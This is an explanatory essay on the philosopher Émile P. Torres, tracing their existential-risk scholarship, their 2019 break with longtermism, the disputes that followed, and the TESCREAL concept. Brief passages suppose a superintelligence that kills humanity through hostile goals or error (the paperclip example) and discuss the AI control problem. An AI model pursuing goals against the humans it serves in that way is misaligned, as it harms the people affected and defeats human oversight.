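# Émile P. Torres: from existential-risk scholar to critic of longtermism and TESCREAL

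## Torres as an existential-risk scholar, and the break of 2019

Émile P. Torres is an American philosopher and historian of ideas who studies human extinction, including what could cause it, how people have thought about it, and whether it would be bad. Torres uses they/them pronouns and published their early work as Phil Torres. For about a decade they belonged to existential risk studies, a small academic field whose members try to foresee and prevent catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. Torres shared the field's main philosophical ideas and defended them in books, journals and magazines. In December 2019 they declared those ideas dangerous, and they have since become one of the best-known critics of their former colleagues. The early work matters for judging the later criticism because Torres once held many of the positions they now attack, and some of the objections already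 appear in papers they wrote while they still accepted the field's ideas.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term existential risk in 2002. It covers human extinction and any other event that would permanently destroy most of humanity's future potential. A permanent world dictatorship would therefore count, even if billions of people lived under it.

Such risks look overwhelmingly important to anyone who reasons by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Highway to Hell*, a Population Balance podcast interview, Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1983 estimate that 500 trillion more people might live if humanity lasted another 10 million years. If each of those lives counts equally, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives in expectation. Bostrom's totals, which include digital people living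 in computer simulations across the universe, run as high as 10<sup>58</sup>. Bostrom drew a rule of thumb called maxipok from this kind of reasoning. It says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good. Torres dates it to about 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both at Oxford, co-founded the charity Giving What We Can. The movement first focused on global poverty. Longtermism grew out of EA and holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or, in its strong version, the top priority. Transhumanism, which is older than both, holds that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Many transhumanists hope for posthumans, biological or digital beings that descend from or replace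 humans and far exceed their abilities.

These ideas meet in existential risk studies. In a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) describe a first wave of scholars with a transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook and a second wave of longtermists. A first-wave transhumanist could regard never reaching the posthuman future as an existential catastrophe, even if ordinary humans lived on.

Torres grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family in Maryland, and has traced their interest in the end of the world to the talk they heard there of the Rapture, when believers are suddenly taken up into heaven. They later became an atheist, and earned a degree in philosophy from the University of Maryland in 2007 and a master's in neuroscience from Brandeis University in 2009. The biographical note in *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Danaylov, 2023) lists their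 roles in the field: research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, writer for the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies), speaker at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and, for several months of 2019, visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Torres began a doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover in 2020 and published *Human Extinction*, a history of the idea and its ethics, in 2023. They then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Case Western Reserve University and an affiliation with the research institute Data & Society. Torres hosts the podcast *Dystopia Now* with the comedian Kate Willett.

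### The two books and agential risk

Torres's first book, *The End: What Science and Religion Tell Us About the Apocalypse* (2016), covers both secular risks and religious prophecy. In Mountain Beltway's *The End, by Phil Torres* (2019), a geology teacher who had invited Torres to speak to his class described the book as an approachable survey of eschatology, the study of the end of the world. *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017) is closer to a textbook. It covers risks ranging from asteroids and supervolcanoes to nanotechnology and machine superintelligence, then strategies for reducing them. Torres argued in it that avoiding an existential catastrophe should be among humanity's highest moral priorities, which is very nearly the longtermist position.

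The astronomer Martin Rees wrote the book's foreword. Umbrello's (2018) review, *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, warmly recommended the book to students. Umbrello's one complaint was that Torres used "posthuman" without distinguishing its transhumanist meaning from its meaning in critical theory. Umbrello worked at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Torres had been an affiliate scholar.

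Umbrello singled out agential risk as new. This is Torres's term for the danger from people or other agents who would use a destructive technology, as distinct from the technology itself. A weapon does damage only when someone uses it, on purpose or by mistake. Torres (2016) complained in *Agential Risks* that scholars had written at length about engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons but almost nothing about who would use them, apart from passing references to "psychopaths" and "terrorists".

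*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) uses a thought experiment to show that the danger depends on people's willingness to use world-destroying weapons as well as their access to them. World A has many such weapons, and almost everyone can get them. World B has only one, which a quarter of the population can get. World B would seem much safer if the two populations were alike, but Torres stipulates that pacifists inhabit A and psychopaths inhabit B.

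Considering agents' motives also rules out many commonly suspected groups, leaving five types of agent. Anyone who deliberately set out to cause human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everybody else's. Most terrorists don't want that. Extinction would have defeated the Irish Republican Army's aim of reclaiming Northern Ireland, and North Korea's leaders need a country to rule. Torres separately discusses what they call a stagnation risk, a permanent collapse or tyranny that people survive, because an agent can want that without wanting anyone dead.

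| Type of agent | What might move it | Torres's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Goals that human beings stand in the way of, or plain error | Hypothetical: a machine that turns all available atoms into paperclips |
| Idiosyncratic actors | Private grievance, or a wish to kill as many people as possible | The Columbine school killers; Marvin Heemeyer, who bulldozed buildings in a Colorado town |
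| Ecoterrorists | Saving the biosphere from humans, or ending industrial society | James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel in 2010; Ted Kaczynski |
| Religious terrorists | Belief that the world must be destroyed to be saved | Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
| Rogue states | Expansion and total control (mainly a stagnation risk) | Hypothetical: North Korea as a world government |

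In the shorter article, Torres adds negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. Taken literally, the doctrine seems to imply that killing everyone painlessly would be right, since nobody would be left to suffer. Torres was already worrying about what a moral theory might lead someone to do if they believed it completely and had the means to act on it.

Torres admits that no notable group has combined the wish to die with the wish to kill everyone. Aum Shinrikyo expected its own faithful to survive the coming war, and the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed only themselves. The individual cases rest on guesses about what somebody would have done with a "doomsday button". Torres thinks the Columbine killers would have pressed it, which is plausible but impossible to check. In a footnote, Torres concedes that such examples may seem too anecdotal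 for science, but replies that rare individuals are what matters once a single person can destroy the world. The reply is limited but seems right. If one person in a hundred million wanted everyone dead, a world of 10 billion would hold a hundred of them. The police could deal with them while the means of killing everyone stayed hard to get, but they would be much more dangerous if those means became easy to get.

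Torres's figures for accidents are starker than those for malice. Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people in which only 500 have access to a doomsday button, each with a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The probability that none of them does so is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, so civilisation has a more than 99 per cent chance of ending within ten years. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that the 500 err independently and that one error is enough to end civilisation. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of disaster drops to about 39 per cent, which is still unacceptably high.

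Torres expected the number of dangerous agents to grow as well, because climate change and biodiversity loss would add to the social stress that feeds apocalyptic movements. This part of *Agential Risks* has held up less well than the arithmetic. Torres advises scholars to watch the year 2076, because it falls close to 1500 in the Islamic calendar, and the date of 19 April, because it is significant to American militias. Torres draws these patterns from a handful of past events, which are too few to support much of a forecast.

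The general idea lasted. *Who shapes global risk*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names two papers that Torres published in 2018 as major early works on the subject. Torres returned to it after the break in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023), and considered it alongside the researcher Luke Kemp's question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. Kemp's "agents of doom" are powerful organisations that produce the dangers in the ordinary course of business, and few lone maniacs would be among those most responsible. Torres proposed combining the two approaches.

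### A friendly superintelligence as the way out

Cheap technology could give small groups the power of armies. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) argued that states could not solve this problem by watching everybody, because the same technologies that make surveillance seem necessary also weaken the state's ability to enforce its laws. Torres saw one plausible solution, a "supersingleton". This would be a version of Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, run by a friendly superintelligence under what Torres called a "post-singularity social contract". Such a system would be tolerable only if somebody had first solved the control problem, the problem of ensuring that an AI more intelligent than humans improves human life. Torres therefore offered the spread of destructive technology as a new reason to prioritize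 that problem.

This remedy is hard to reconcile with Torres's earlier diagnosis, in which superintelligence came first on the list of dangerous agents. Torres had also argued that high intelligence gives little protection against error, since the cleverest species on Earth caused climate change, and that even a friendly superintelligence might destroy humanity by accident. The chapter fits oddly with Torres's later views too. Torres came to count Bostrom's 2019 discussion of global surveillance among the warning signs about longtermism, but in the chapter they objected to mass surveillance only on the grounds that it would fail, and proposed a machine government instead.

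Their other work on AI from these years was orthodox for the field. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), Torres defended AI safety research against Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic*, who had denied that AI was an existential threat. In *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence* (2019), Torres warned that if nobody solved the control problem before the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks), the default result could be everyone dying. Torres therefore called an arms race "profoundly foolish", because safety would suffer.

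In *Facing disaster*, Torres (2018) listed that danger as one of three "Great Challenges", along with environmental degradation and the spread of destructive power through dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Torres argued that any of the three could cause a significant loss of expected value in the future. Torres also published a long critique of the chapter on existential threats in Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, accusing Pinker of misrepresenting his sources and the field.

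The concept of existential risk had bothered Torres for some time. Torres (2015) criticized Bostrom's original definitions in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*. In a 2019 paper in *Inquiry*, Torres compared five definitions and recommended choosing among them by audience, with "human extinction or civilizational collapse" for the public and "a significant loss of expected value" for scholars. At that point, Torres still treated expected value as a proper way for scholars to define existential risk.

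### Space colonisation and doubts about maxipok

A 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* comes closer to the later critic. Bostrom had argued that each delay in settling space forgoes an enormous number of worthwhile lives, but that failing ever to settle it would forgo far more, so that safety should come before speed. Many people in the field took settlement to be a form of safety as well, since a species on many planets is harder to kill. Torres denied this. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher reconstructed the argument in three steps:

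1. Keeping the peace among space colonies would require an interstellar Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for a power strong enough to impose order.
2. Nobody could build one.
3. Colonisation would therefore leave open the possibility of a catastrophic war.

Most of the argument concerns the second step. Colonists living far apart, under different pressures and able to redesign their bodies, would split into species with different emotions and ways of understanding the world. Distance would make common institutions and even conversation difficult, and future weapons might be so destructive that deterrence failed. Torres considered the objection that democracy or trade often keeps the peace between states on Earth without a world government, but replied that the colonies might not be democratic or have anything to trade. Torres also applied the idea of agential risk on this larger scale, with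 one scenario in which a colony of negative utilitarians tries to end all suffering in the universe by killing everyone who can suffer. Torres concluded that any delay in colonisation was "immensely desirable". In a popular version for Nautilus, they wrote that settling the universe could raise the probability of human annihilation.

This argument does not refute maxipok, because if colonisation makes a catastrophe more likely, somebody who follows maxipok should also want to delay it. But Torres also proposed a different rule, maximin, under which people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike maxipok, maximin ignores probabilities, so even a barely possible galactic war can be reason enough to delay colonisation. Staying on Earth also has a terrible worst case, however, because humans confined there will eventually die out. Torres's conclusion therefore also depends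 on the judgement that suffering on a cosmic scale would be worse than extinction. The "suffering risks" in the paper's title are risks of such suffering, and Torres's judgement about them conflicts with the view of anyone whose main concern is the number of happy lives to come.

Danaher found the scenarios rigorous but the inference weak. He thought that colonies which share no resources and rarely communicate have less to fight about, and asked why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing. He also disliked stringing together events that are each barely possible and then demanding precautions against the result. He pointed out that people who reason this way are the most likely to strike first at a speculative threat.

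In a longer and sharper reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković objected that Torres filled the future with posthumans who had kept the territorial drives of evolved animals. He also calculated that Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons would need about 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules to pull the stars of the Milky Way apart, equivalent to converting more than 3,000 suns completely into energy, and that the process would last tens of millions of years. His best point is that messages cross the Solar System in minutes or hours, so a settlement on Mars would have none of the isolation on which Torres's argument depends. The argument has some force against filling the galaxy but very little against settling Mars, yet Torres drew a conclusion about colonisation in general.

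### The break

Torres describes their change of mind in *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a 2023 Truthdig essay. They say they were a "true believer" who promoted longtermism for roughly ten years. Their first doubt came in 2018, from *Here Be Dragons*, a book by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Häggström was broadly sympathetic to longtermism but feared what a political leader might do after taking Bostrom's calculations literally.

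For a year or more after reading Häggström, Torres kept writing as a member of the field, though the space paper shows that they had begun to question one of its rules. In March 2019, *Special Issue* (Häggström and Rhodes, 2019) published ten papers on existential risk, including Torres's *Facing disaster*. Another of the ten, *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), had fourteen authors, including both Häggström and Torres. The warning about an AGI arms race came out a month later.

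A few days before Christmas 2019, Torres posted on social media that they were increasingly convinced that wide acceptance of longtermism would end in catastrophe. Two years later, they argued this at length in essays for general readers. They soon also criticized the concept of existential risk, on which the field is based. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a writer who is evidently Torres links to their own paper criticizing the "radical utopianism" behind the usual notion of existential risk.

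In 2016 Torres had asked which beliefs could lead a sincere person to destroy the world, and had looked among cults, radical environmentalists and negative utilitarians. In the Truthdig essay they asked the same question about their former colleagues, and argued that belief in a utopia of almost infinite value, combined with broadly utilitarian reasoning, could lead people to justify nearly anything.

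Torres says that the Future of Life Institute ousted them and removed their writing from its website after they turned against its techno-optimism and argued for a moratorium on AI development. Torres is the only source for the reason and the sequence of events; Danaylov records only that Torres used to write for the Institute.

Torres quotes the threats, so there is a little more evidence for them. In October 2022 an anonymous account warned that "an EA superhero will break your kneecaps", and a different account repeated the message the next day. In November someone emailed Torres to say they should get psychiatric help "before it's too late, buddy", and another anonymous account then threatened to expose private information about Torres. Torres attributes the email to someone in the movement. But the senders hid their names, and a message that mentions EA could come from an effective altruist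 or from an outsider who enjoys the quarrel.

Torres offers two other pieces of evidence about the atmosphere. In 2019 the critic Simon Knutsson wrote that he feared for his safety, and that his impression was that some people in EA and existential risk circles were unusually ready to think killing could be right. In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published a long critique of their movement anonymously, citing the risk to their careers and future funding. Their anonymity supports the claim that dissent had professional consequences, but it isn't evidence that anyone planned violence.

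Torres kept some ties to existential risk studies. The 2023 paper on agential risk appeared through Stanford, and SJ Beard, Torres's co-author on the history of the field, was a researcher at the Cambridge centre where Torres had been a visitor in 2019.

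## The case against longtermism and the replies

Torres set out their objections for general readers in two essays of 2021, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs and *Against longtermism* in Aeon. By then they saw longtermism as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Read together, the essays contain an argument in four steps:

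1. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now.
2. The value of all those lives adds up, and a life that has not yet begun counts for as much as one in progress.
3. A tiny cut in the chance of existential catastrophe is therefore worth more than preventing enormous suffering today.
4. Somebody who believed this and had power could ignore terrible harms, or commit them.

The first three steps are the longtermists' own reasoning in its simplest form, and Torres rejects the second. The fourth is Torres's prediction about what believers might do.

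### How a tiny probability becomes a million lives

Torres took their main example from two Oxford philosophers. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, start from a cautious scenario in which humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, with 10 billion lives in each century. That makes 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. Suppose somebody lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10<sup>-8</sup>. The expected gain is

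10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup>,

or a million lives. Their main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, which allows for space settlement and digital minds, raises the gain to ten quadrillion.

Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other makes the extra 10<sup>14</sup> lives very slightly more likely. Torres says that because the options have equal value, the two philosophers would have to flip a coin.

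This result depends on a large future, on ranking options by expected value even when the probabilities are tiny, and on total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing). It also requires that future lives be good on average and that someone be able to lower the risk by the stated amount.

Torres mainly objects to total utilitarianism. In *A harmful idea*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, Torres compares Joey, who hides a bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, with Suzy, whose invention will prevent a million people from being born then. If the lost wellbeing is the same, a total utilitarian must consider the two results equally bad. Torres thinks Joey has a million victims and Suzy has none.

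Greaves and MacAskill provisionally adopt total utilitarianism and expected value, then argue that several alternatives support much the same conclusion. They worry more about "fanaticism", the willingness to give up almost anything for a tiny chance of a huge payoff. In their example, an agent can save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble is worth a thousand times more in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one. They reply that a society faces better odds, since $1 billion spent well on AI safety might have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. They admit the reply is weaker for a single donor.

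The same assumption about utilitarianism lies behind the best-known complaint about Torres's quotations. Torres quotes a sentence in which Bostrom gives the top four places on a list of priorities to lowering existential risk, but leaves out its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, pointed out the omission and said that Bostrom was exploring a theory he did not hold. She also noted that right after calling a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a small misstep for mankind", Bostrom suggests that people should perhaps regard it, like extinction, as unimaginably bad. Torres reprinted the first part of her criticism in *A harmful idea* and replied that the target was the view, whoever held it, and that the words "unimaginably bad" have almost no effect on the arguments in Bostrom's writings. This is a fair defence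 of Torres's argument, but it does little to justify the quotation, because a reader of the essays would think that Bostrom was giving everyone an instruction.

### Does the argument need a techno-utopia?

In Current Affairs, Torres says that longtermists understand humanity's "potential" as subjugating nature, replacing humans with posthumans, colonising the universe and filling it with simulated people. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021), Haydn Belfield had already objected to the same account in an earlier mini-book by Torres. Belfield granted that many of the criticisms applied to Bostrom, but not to newer longtermists such as Toby Ord. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would decide what it wants before it redesigns itself or settles much of space. If people then chose to remain human and stay on Earth, longtermists need not count that as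 a catastrophe. Belfield added that the argument for longtermism works even if humanity lasts only as long as an average mammal species.

Greaves and MacAskill offer a way to check this last point by estimating how many lives, or the equivalent in value, each $100 would save in expectation under three assumptions about the size of the future. For comparison, $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives in the near term.

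| Use of $100 | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If humanity stays on Earth, bednets do far more expected good per dollar than the asteroid search and slightly more than pandemic work. Only AI safety work still does more than bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for that estimate. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Belfield is therefore right that longtermism doesn't require a galaxy of simulated minds, but without space settlement or digital people, this version of the case depends on guesses about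 the risk from AI and how much spending would reduce it.

Torres replied to the charge of conflation by specifying which longtermism they opposed. In *A harmful idea*, they wrote that they were attacking the longtermism of Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and MacAskill, and would even call themselves a longtermist of another sort. A few months earlier, they had told readers of Current Affairs to care about the long term but not to be longtermists. In The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism*, Rupert Read called instead for "true long-term thinking". The article praised Torres's argument and complained that one faction had taken over the word.

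Longtermists who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about how much it requires. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of the view, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is plausible. Greaves and MacAskill had likewise limited their claim to a world that spends very little on the far future, and were unsure whether it would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to such work.

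### Climate change

Climate change is Torres's main example of a harm that longtermists might neglect. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the field, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk unless runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable. Torres points to the people who would suffer from less extreme warming, including 18 million Bangladeshis who may lose their homes by 2050. Torres also writes in Aeon that, on the longtermists' cosmic view, a disaster that cut the population by three quarters for 2,000 years would matter about as much as a stubbed toe at the age of two matters to a man of 90.

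Torres objects to the ranking first because they think Ord's method of estimating the probabilities is dubious. This is reasonable, since nobody can observe how often civilisations fail to recover. They also object to the longtermist definition of existential risk. *A harmful idea* surprisingly concedes that climate change probably isn't an existential risk under that definition, but Torres complains that the definition puts a nuclear war in which 9 billion people starve in the same class as 800 million happy years at today's level of technology. They say climate change would certainly qualify under a more sensible definition.

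Balwit replied that someone can decline to call something an existential risk without being content with it, just as calling a crime murder instead of genocide does not excuse it. Longtermists study climate change and donate to fight it, she wrote, but they give more to AI safety, partly because so many others already fund climate work. Torres protested that they had never accused longtermists of not caring at all. This is true, but the Aeon essay says that on the longtermist view "we ought not to worry much" about disasters that are not existential.

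Torres also overstates how much Ord's figures diminish the importance of climate change. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10<sup>14</sup> future lives is an expected loss of 100 billion lives, so a longtermist who accepts Ord's estimate should think climate change tremendously important. A hundredfold difference in risk also doesn't settle where the next dollar should go, because that depends partly on what the dollar would achieve. Belfield, a longtermist himself, disagrees with the priority Ord gives to climate change. Torres has a stronger objection to the reasons for caring about climate change, since in this calculation nearly all its importance comes from the small chance of a permanent collapse and almost none from the displaced Bangladeshis.

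### Lives in rich countries

Torres's most bitterly disputed example comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, an early defence of longtermism. Beckstead reasoned that people in rich countries produce and innovate more, so saving their lives may have larger effects on later generations. It therefore seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Torres argued that this reasoning supports white supremacy in the sense used by some scholars, who mean a system that maintains white people's advantages regardless of anyone's intentions.

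Balwit answered that Beckstead gave all lives the same intrinsic value and was discussing their indirect effects. Balwit added that other things are not equal, because a donation saves far more lives in poor countries. Beckstead had given thousands of dollars to poverty charities on a graduate student's income. Torres praised the donations but said in *A harmful idea* that a theory has gone wrong if it favours the rich even in principle. Torres argued that if a theory implied that people should kill babies, nobody would be reassured to learn that the circumstances never arise in practice.

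Belfield thought the accusation ironic, given that longtermists speak for future people who have no vote or voice. In a comment on Belfield's post, a co-director of the Cambridge centre that Torres had visited shared the worry that a small elite from rich countries had shaped the field. But he found the charge of white supremacy so hurtful that it ended any discussion, since most people take it to mean that someone believes white people should dominate others.

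Balwit's appeal to costs shows that a longtermist donor today has good reason to help poor countries first. But that reason could disappear if the costs changed, so the appeal does not fully answer the objection to the passage. Torres is right that this ought to trouble longtermists, but the label made it easier for them to talk about the insult instead.

### From neglect to atrocity

Torres's larger fear is that believers might deliberately harm people, not just fail to help them. Torres told Farsight, a magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, that "true believers" could use the ideology to justify violence. To someone who thinks utopia has almost infinite value, any finite harm looks acceptable if it makes utopia sufficiently more likely.

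The standard illustration comes from Olle Häggström, whose book first made Torres doubt longtermism. In his scenario, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström feared that a president who took Bostrom's argument to heart might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

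Even with Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population figure, 10<sup>14</sup>, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would save 100 million expected lives, more than Germany's population of about 84 million. But a nuclear attack could start a wider war, and if that raised the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, the president would have made things worse even by longtermist standards. A longtermist who calculated correctly would therefore not attack Germany, but only because the expected harm exceeded the expected benefit. Torres wants a moral theory on which killing 84 million innocent people is wrong independently of any such calculation.

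The longtermists Greaves and MacAskill say that people ought to choose what is best for the far future when the stakes are high and no "serious side-constraints", such as the prohibition on torture, stand in the way. They deny that their arguments could justify atrocities, because such constraints are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always a less terrible way to achieve a similar benefit. They write that France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

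This answers the charge that longtermism as such permits mass murder. It leaves some room for Torres's worry, because a "nearly absolute" limit is weak protection when 10<sup>24</sup> lives may be at stake, and a frightened leader may not see the less terrible option. Torres acknowledged in Current Affairs that some longtermists accept limits, but pointed out that Bostrom had kept pre-emptive violence and global surveillance among the options. In 2002 Bostrom argued for being ready to strike first as a last resort, even against a sovereign state, to prevent an existential catastrophe. In his 2019 paper on surveillance, he asked what could protect a world in which cheap technology lets almost anyone destroy a city.

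Belfield rejected Bostrom's surveillance proposal because he thinks it targets the wrong people. Armies and large companies have created most of the dangers so far, he argued, so monitoring every individual would add little safety at great cost. Torres's own early work on lone "omnicidal" agents would have supported Bostrom on this point. To the objection about mass murder, Belfield replied that philosophers have long raised it against every form of utilitarianism, and that people with other moral views face terrible choices too.

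Even some utilitarians were sympathetic to the objection. Peter Singer, whose writings helped inspire effective altruism, credited Torres with showing that a longtermist outlook can make present problems seem almost insignificant while "providing a rationale for doing almost anything" to survive and spread beyond Earth. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant in *Is existential risk a useless category* disliked Torres's references to white supremacy but quoted Häggström's scenario at length and wanted the movement to address the danger of active harm.

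### Yudkowsky's airstrikes and the attack on Altman's home

Torres cites as a real example Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement, and to run some risk of nuclear war. Torres interprets him as willing to let most of humanity die so that the survivors might one day reach the stars.

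Yudkowsky's essay supports the part about nuclear risk. His plan also goes further than enforcing an arms treaty, the comparison his defenders make, because bombing a country that never signed would be a grave breach of its sovereignty. But he wants states to use the force, and his stated reason is that AI would otherwise kill everyone now alive, including children. A person can find that reason sufficient without counting future lives. The part about the stars comes from a reply Yudkowsky gave on social media when someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that enough should survive to rebuild the population, which would leave a chance of reaching the stars someday. Torres's reading fits that reply much better than it fits the essay.

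The same distinction matters for the April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Even if the attacker feared extinction, that would not make longtermism the cause. Someone who expects AI to kill their family would have just as strong a motive if humanity had only a century left. Such a fear would lend some support to Torres's broader point that people who believe everything is at stake may stop observing ordinary limits, but that point would also apply to frightened people who have never heard of longtermism.

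### *What We Owe the Future* and FTX

MacAskill brought longtermism to a mass audience in August 2022 with *What We Owe the Future*. The book rests on three modest claims: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and people today can make their lives better. Torres regarded this as marketing for a much stranger doctrine, a complaint they had already made in *A harmful idea*. They wrote there that most readers would take such phrases to mean that people matter no matter when they live, which Torres accepts. Under the stronger doctrine, it is also important that as many happy people as possible come into existence.

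The book defends a weaker longtermism than the strong version in MacAskill's paper with Greaves, but doing so in a popular book isn't deceptive, and MacAskill devotes a whole chapter to whether creating happy people is good. Torres also disputed his treatment of climate change, especially the suggestion that crops could survive 15 degrees of warming in most regions. Torres was already suspicious of longtermists on this subject, and had quoted in Current Affairs an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who feared that the movement would lose credibility and potential recruits if it seemed not to appreciate how severe climate change was.

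Three months after the book appeared, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had followed the effective altruists' advice to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the money. He had become one of the largest funders of longtermist work. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Torres took the affair as a warning about what happens when people think a grand enough end justifies the means.

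Bankman-Fried's own words lend this some support. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about 0.1 per cent. This is the fanaticism that Greaves and MacAskill had worried about, and Bankman-Fried had billions of dollars to spend.

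This does not show that Bankman-Fried took his customers' money for the sake of future generations. People commit fraud without any philosophical motive, and the limits Greaves and MacAskill accept would presumably rule it out. Torres had complained in *A harmful idea* that no critic could compete with the $46.1 billion then committed to effective altruist causes. Bankman-Fried's fortune made up a large part of that sum, and that fortune disappeared within days.

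## TESCREAL: the concept, the evidence and the objections

By 2023 Torres had come to see longtermism as the newest part of an older and larger group of ideologies. Torres developed this view with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias and founded the research institute DAIR. Gebru had approached Torres about writing a paper on how eugenics influenced the effort to build AGI. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a joint event, the two recall that they kept getting stuck on introductions while drafting it. To introduce Bostrom, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, was close to a leading cosmist and helped found longtermism. The next person needed a similar list. Torres proposed replacing these lists with an acronym that put the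 ideologies in roughly the order in which they emerged.

| Letters | Ideology | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Enhancing humans beyond their biological limits |
| E | Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, which flourished around 1990 |
| S | Singularitarianism | The belief that people should help bring about the singularity, when technological change outruns human understanding |
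| C | Cosmism | The hope of merging with machines, settling space and re-engineering the universe |
| R | Rationalism | A community devoted to better reasoning, centred on Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong |
| EA | Effective altruism | Doing the most good by evidence and calculation |
| L | Longtermism | Giving priority to the long-term future |

Torres explained the term to general readers in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The journal First Monday published the finished paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in April 2024. In it Gebru and Torres make three separate claims:

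1. The seven ideologies form a single bundle.
2. The bundle descends from Anglo-American eugenics.
3. The bundle drives the race to build AGI.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

### How far the seven belong together

Much of the case for treating the ideologies as a single bundle is that the same people were involved in several of them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both belonged to the early Extropian movement. Yudkowsky went on to found LessWrong, and Bostrom's institute in Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ben Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* and gave AGI its name, was another former Extropian. Torres compares the bundle to suburban sprawl, where towns have grown into one another until nobody can find the borders.

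The bundle's members also share a picture of the future in which technology ends scarcity and death, and posthumans spread across the universe. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), which summarizes the First Monday paper, lists this mixture of utopia and apocalypse among their common properties, along with shared roots, discriminatory attitudes and influence in the technology industry.

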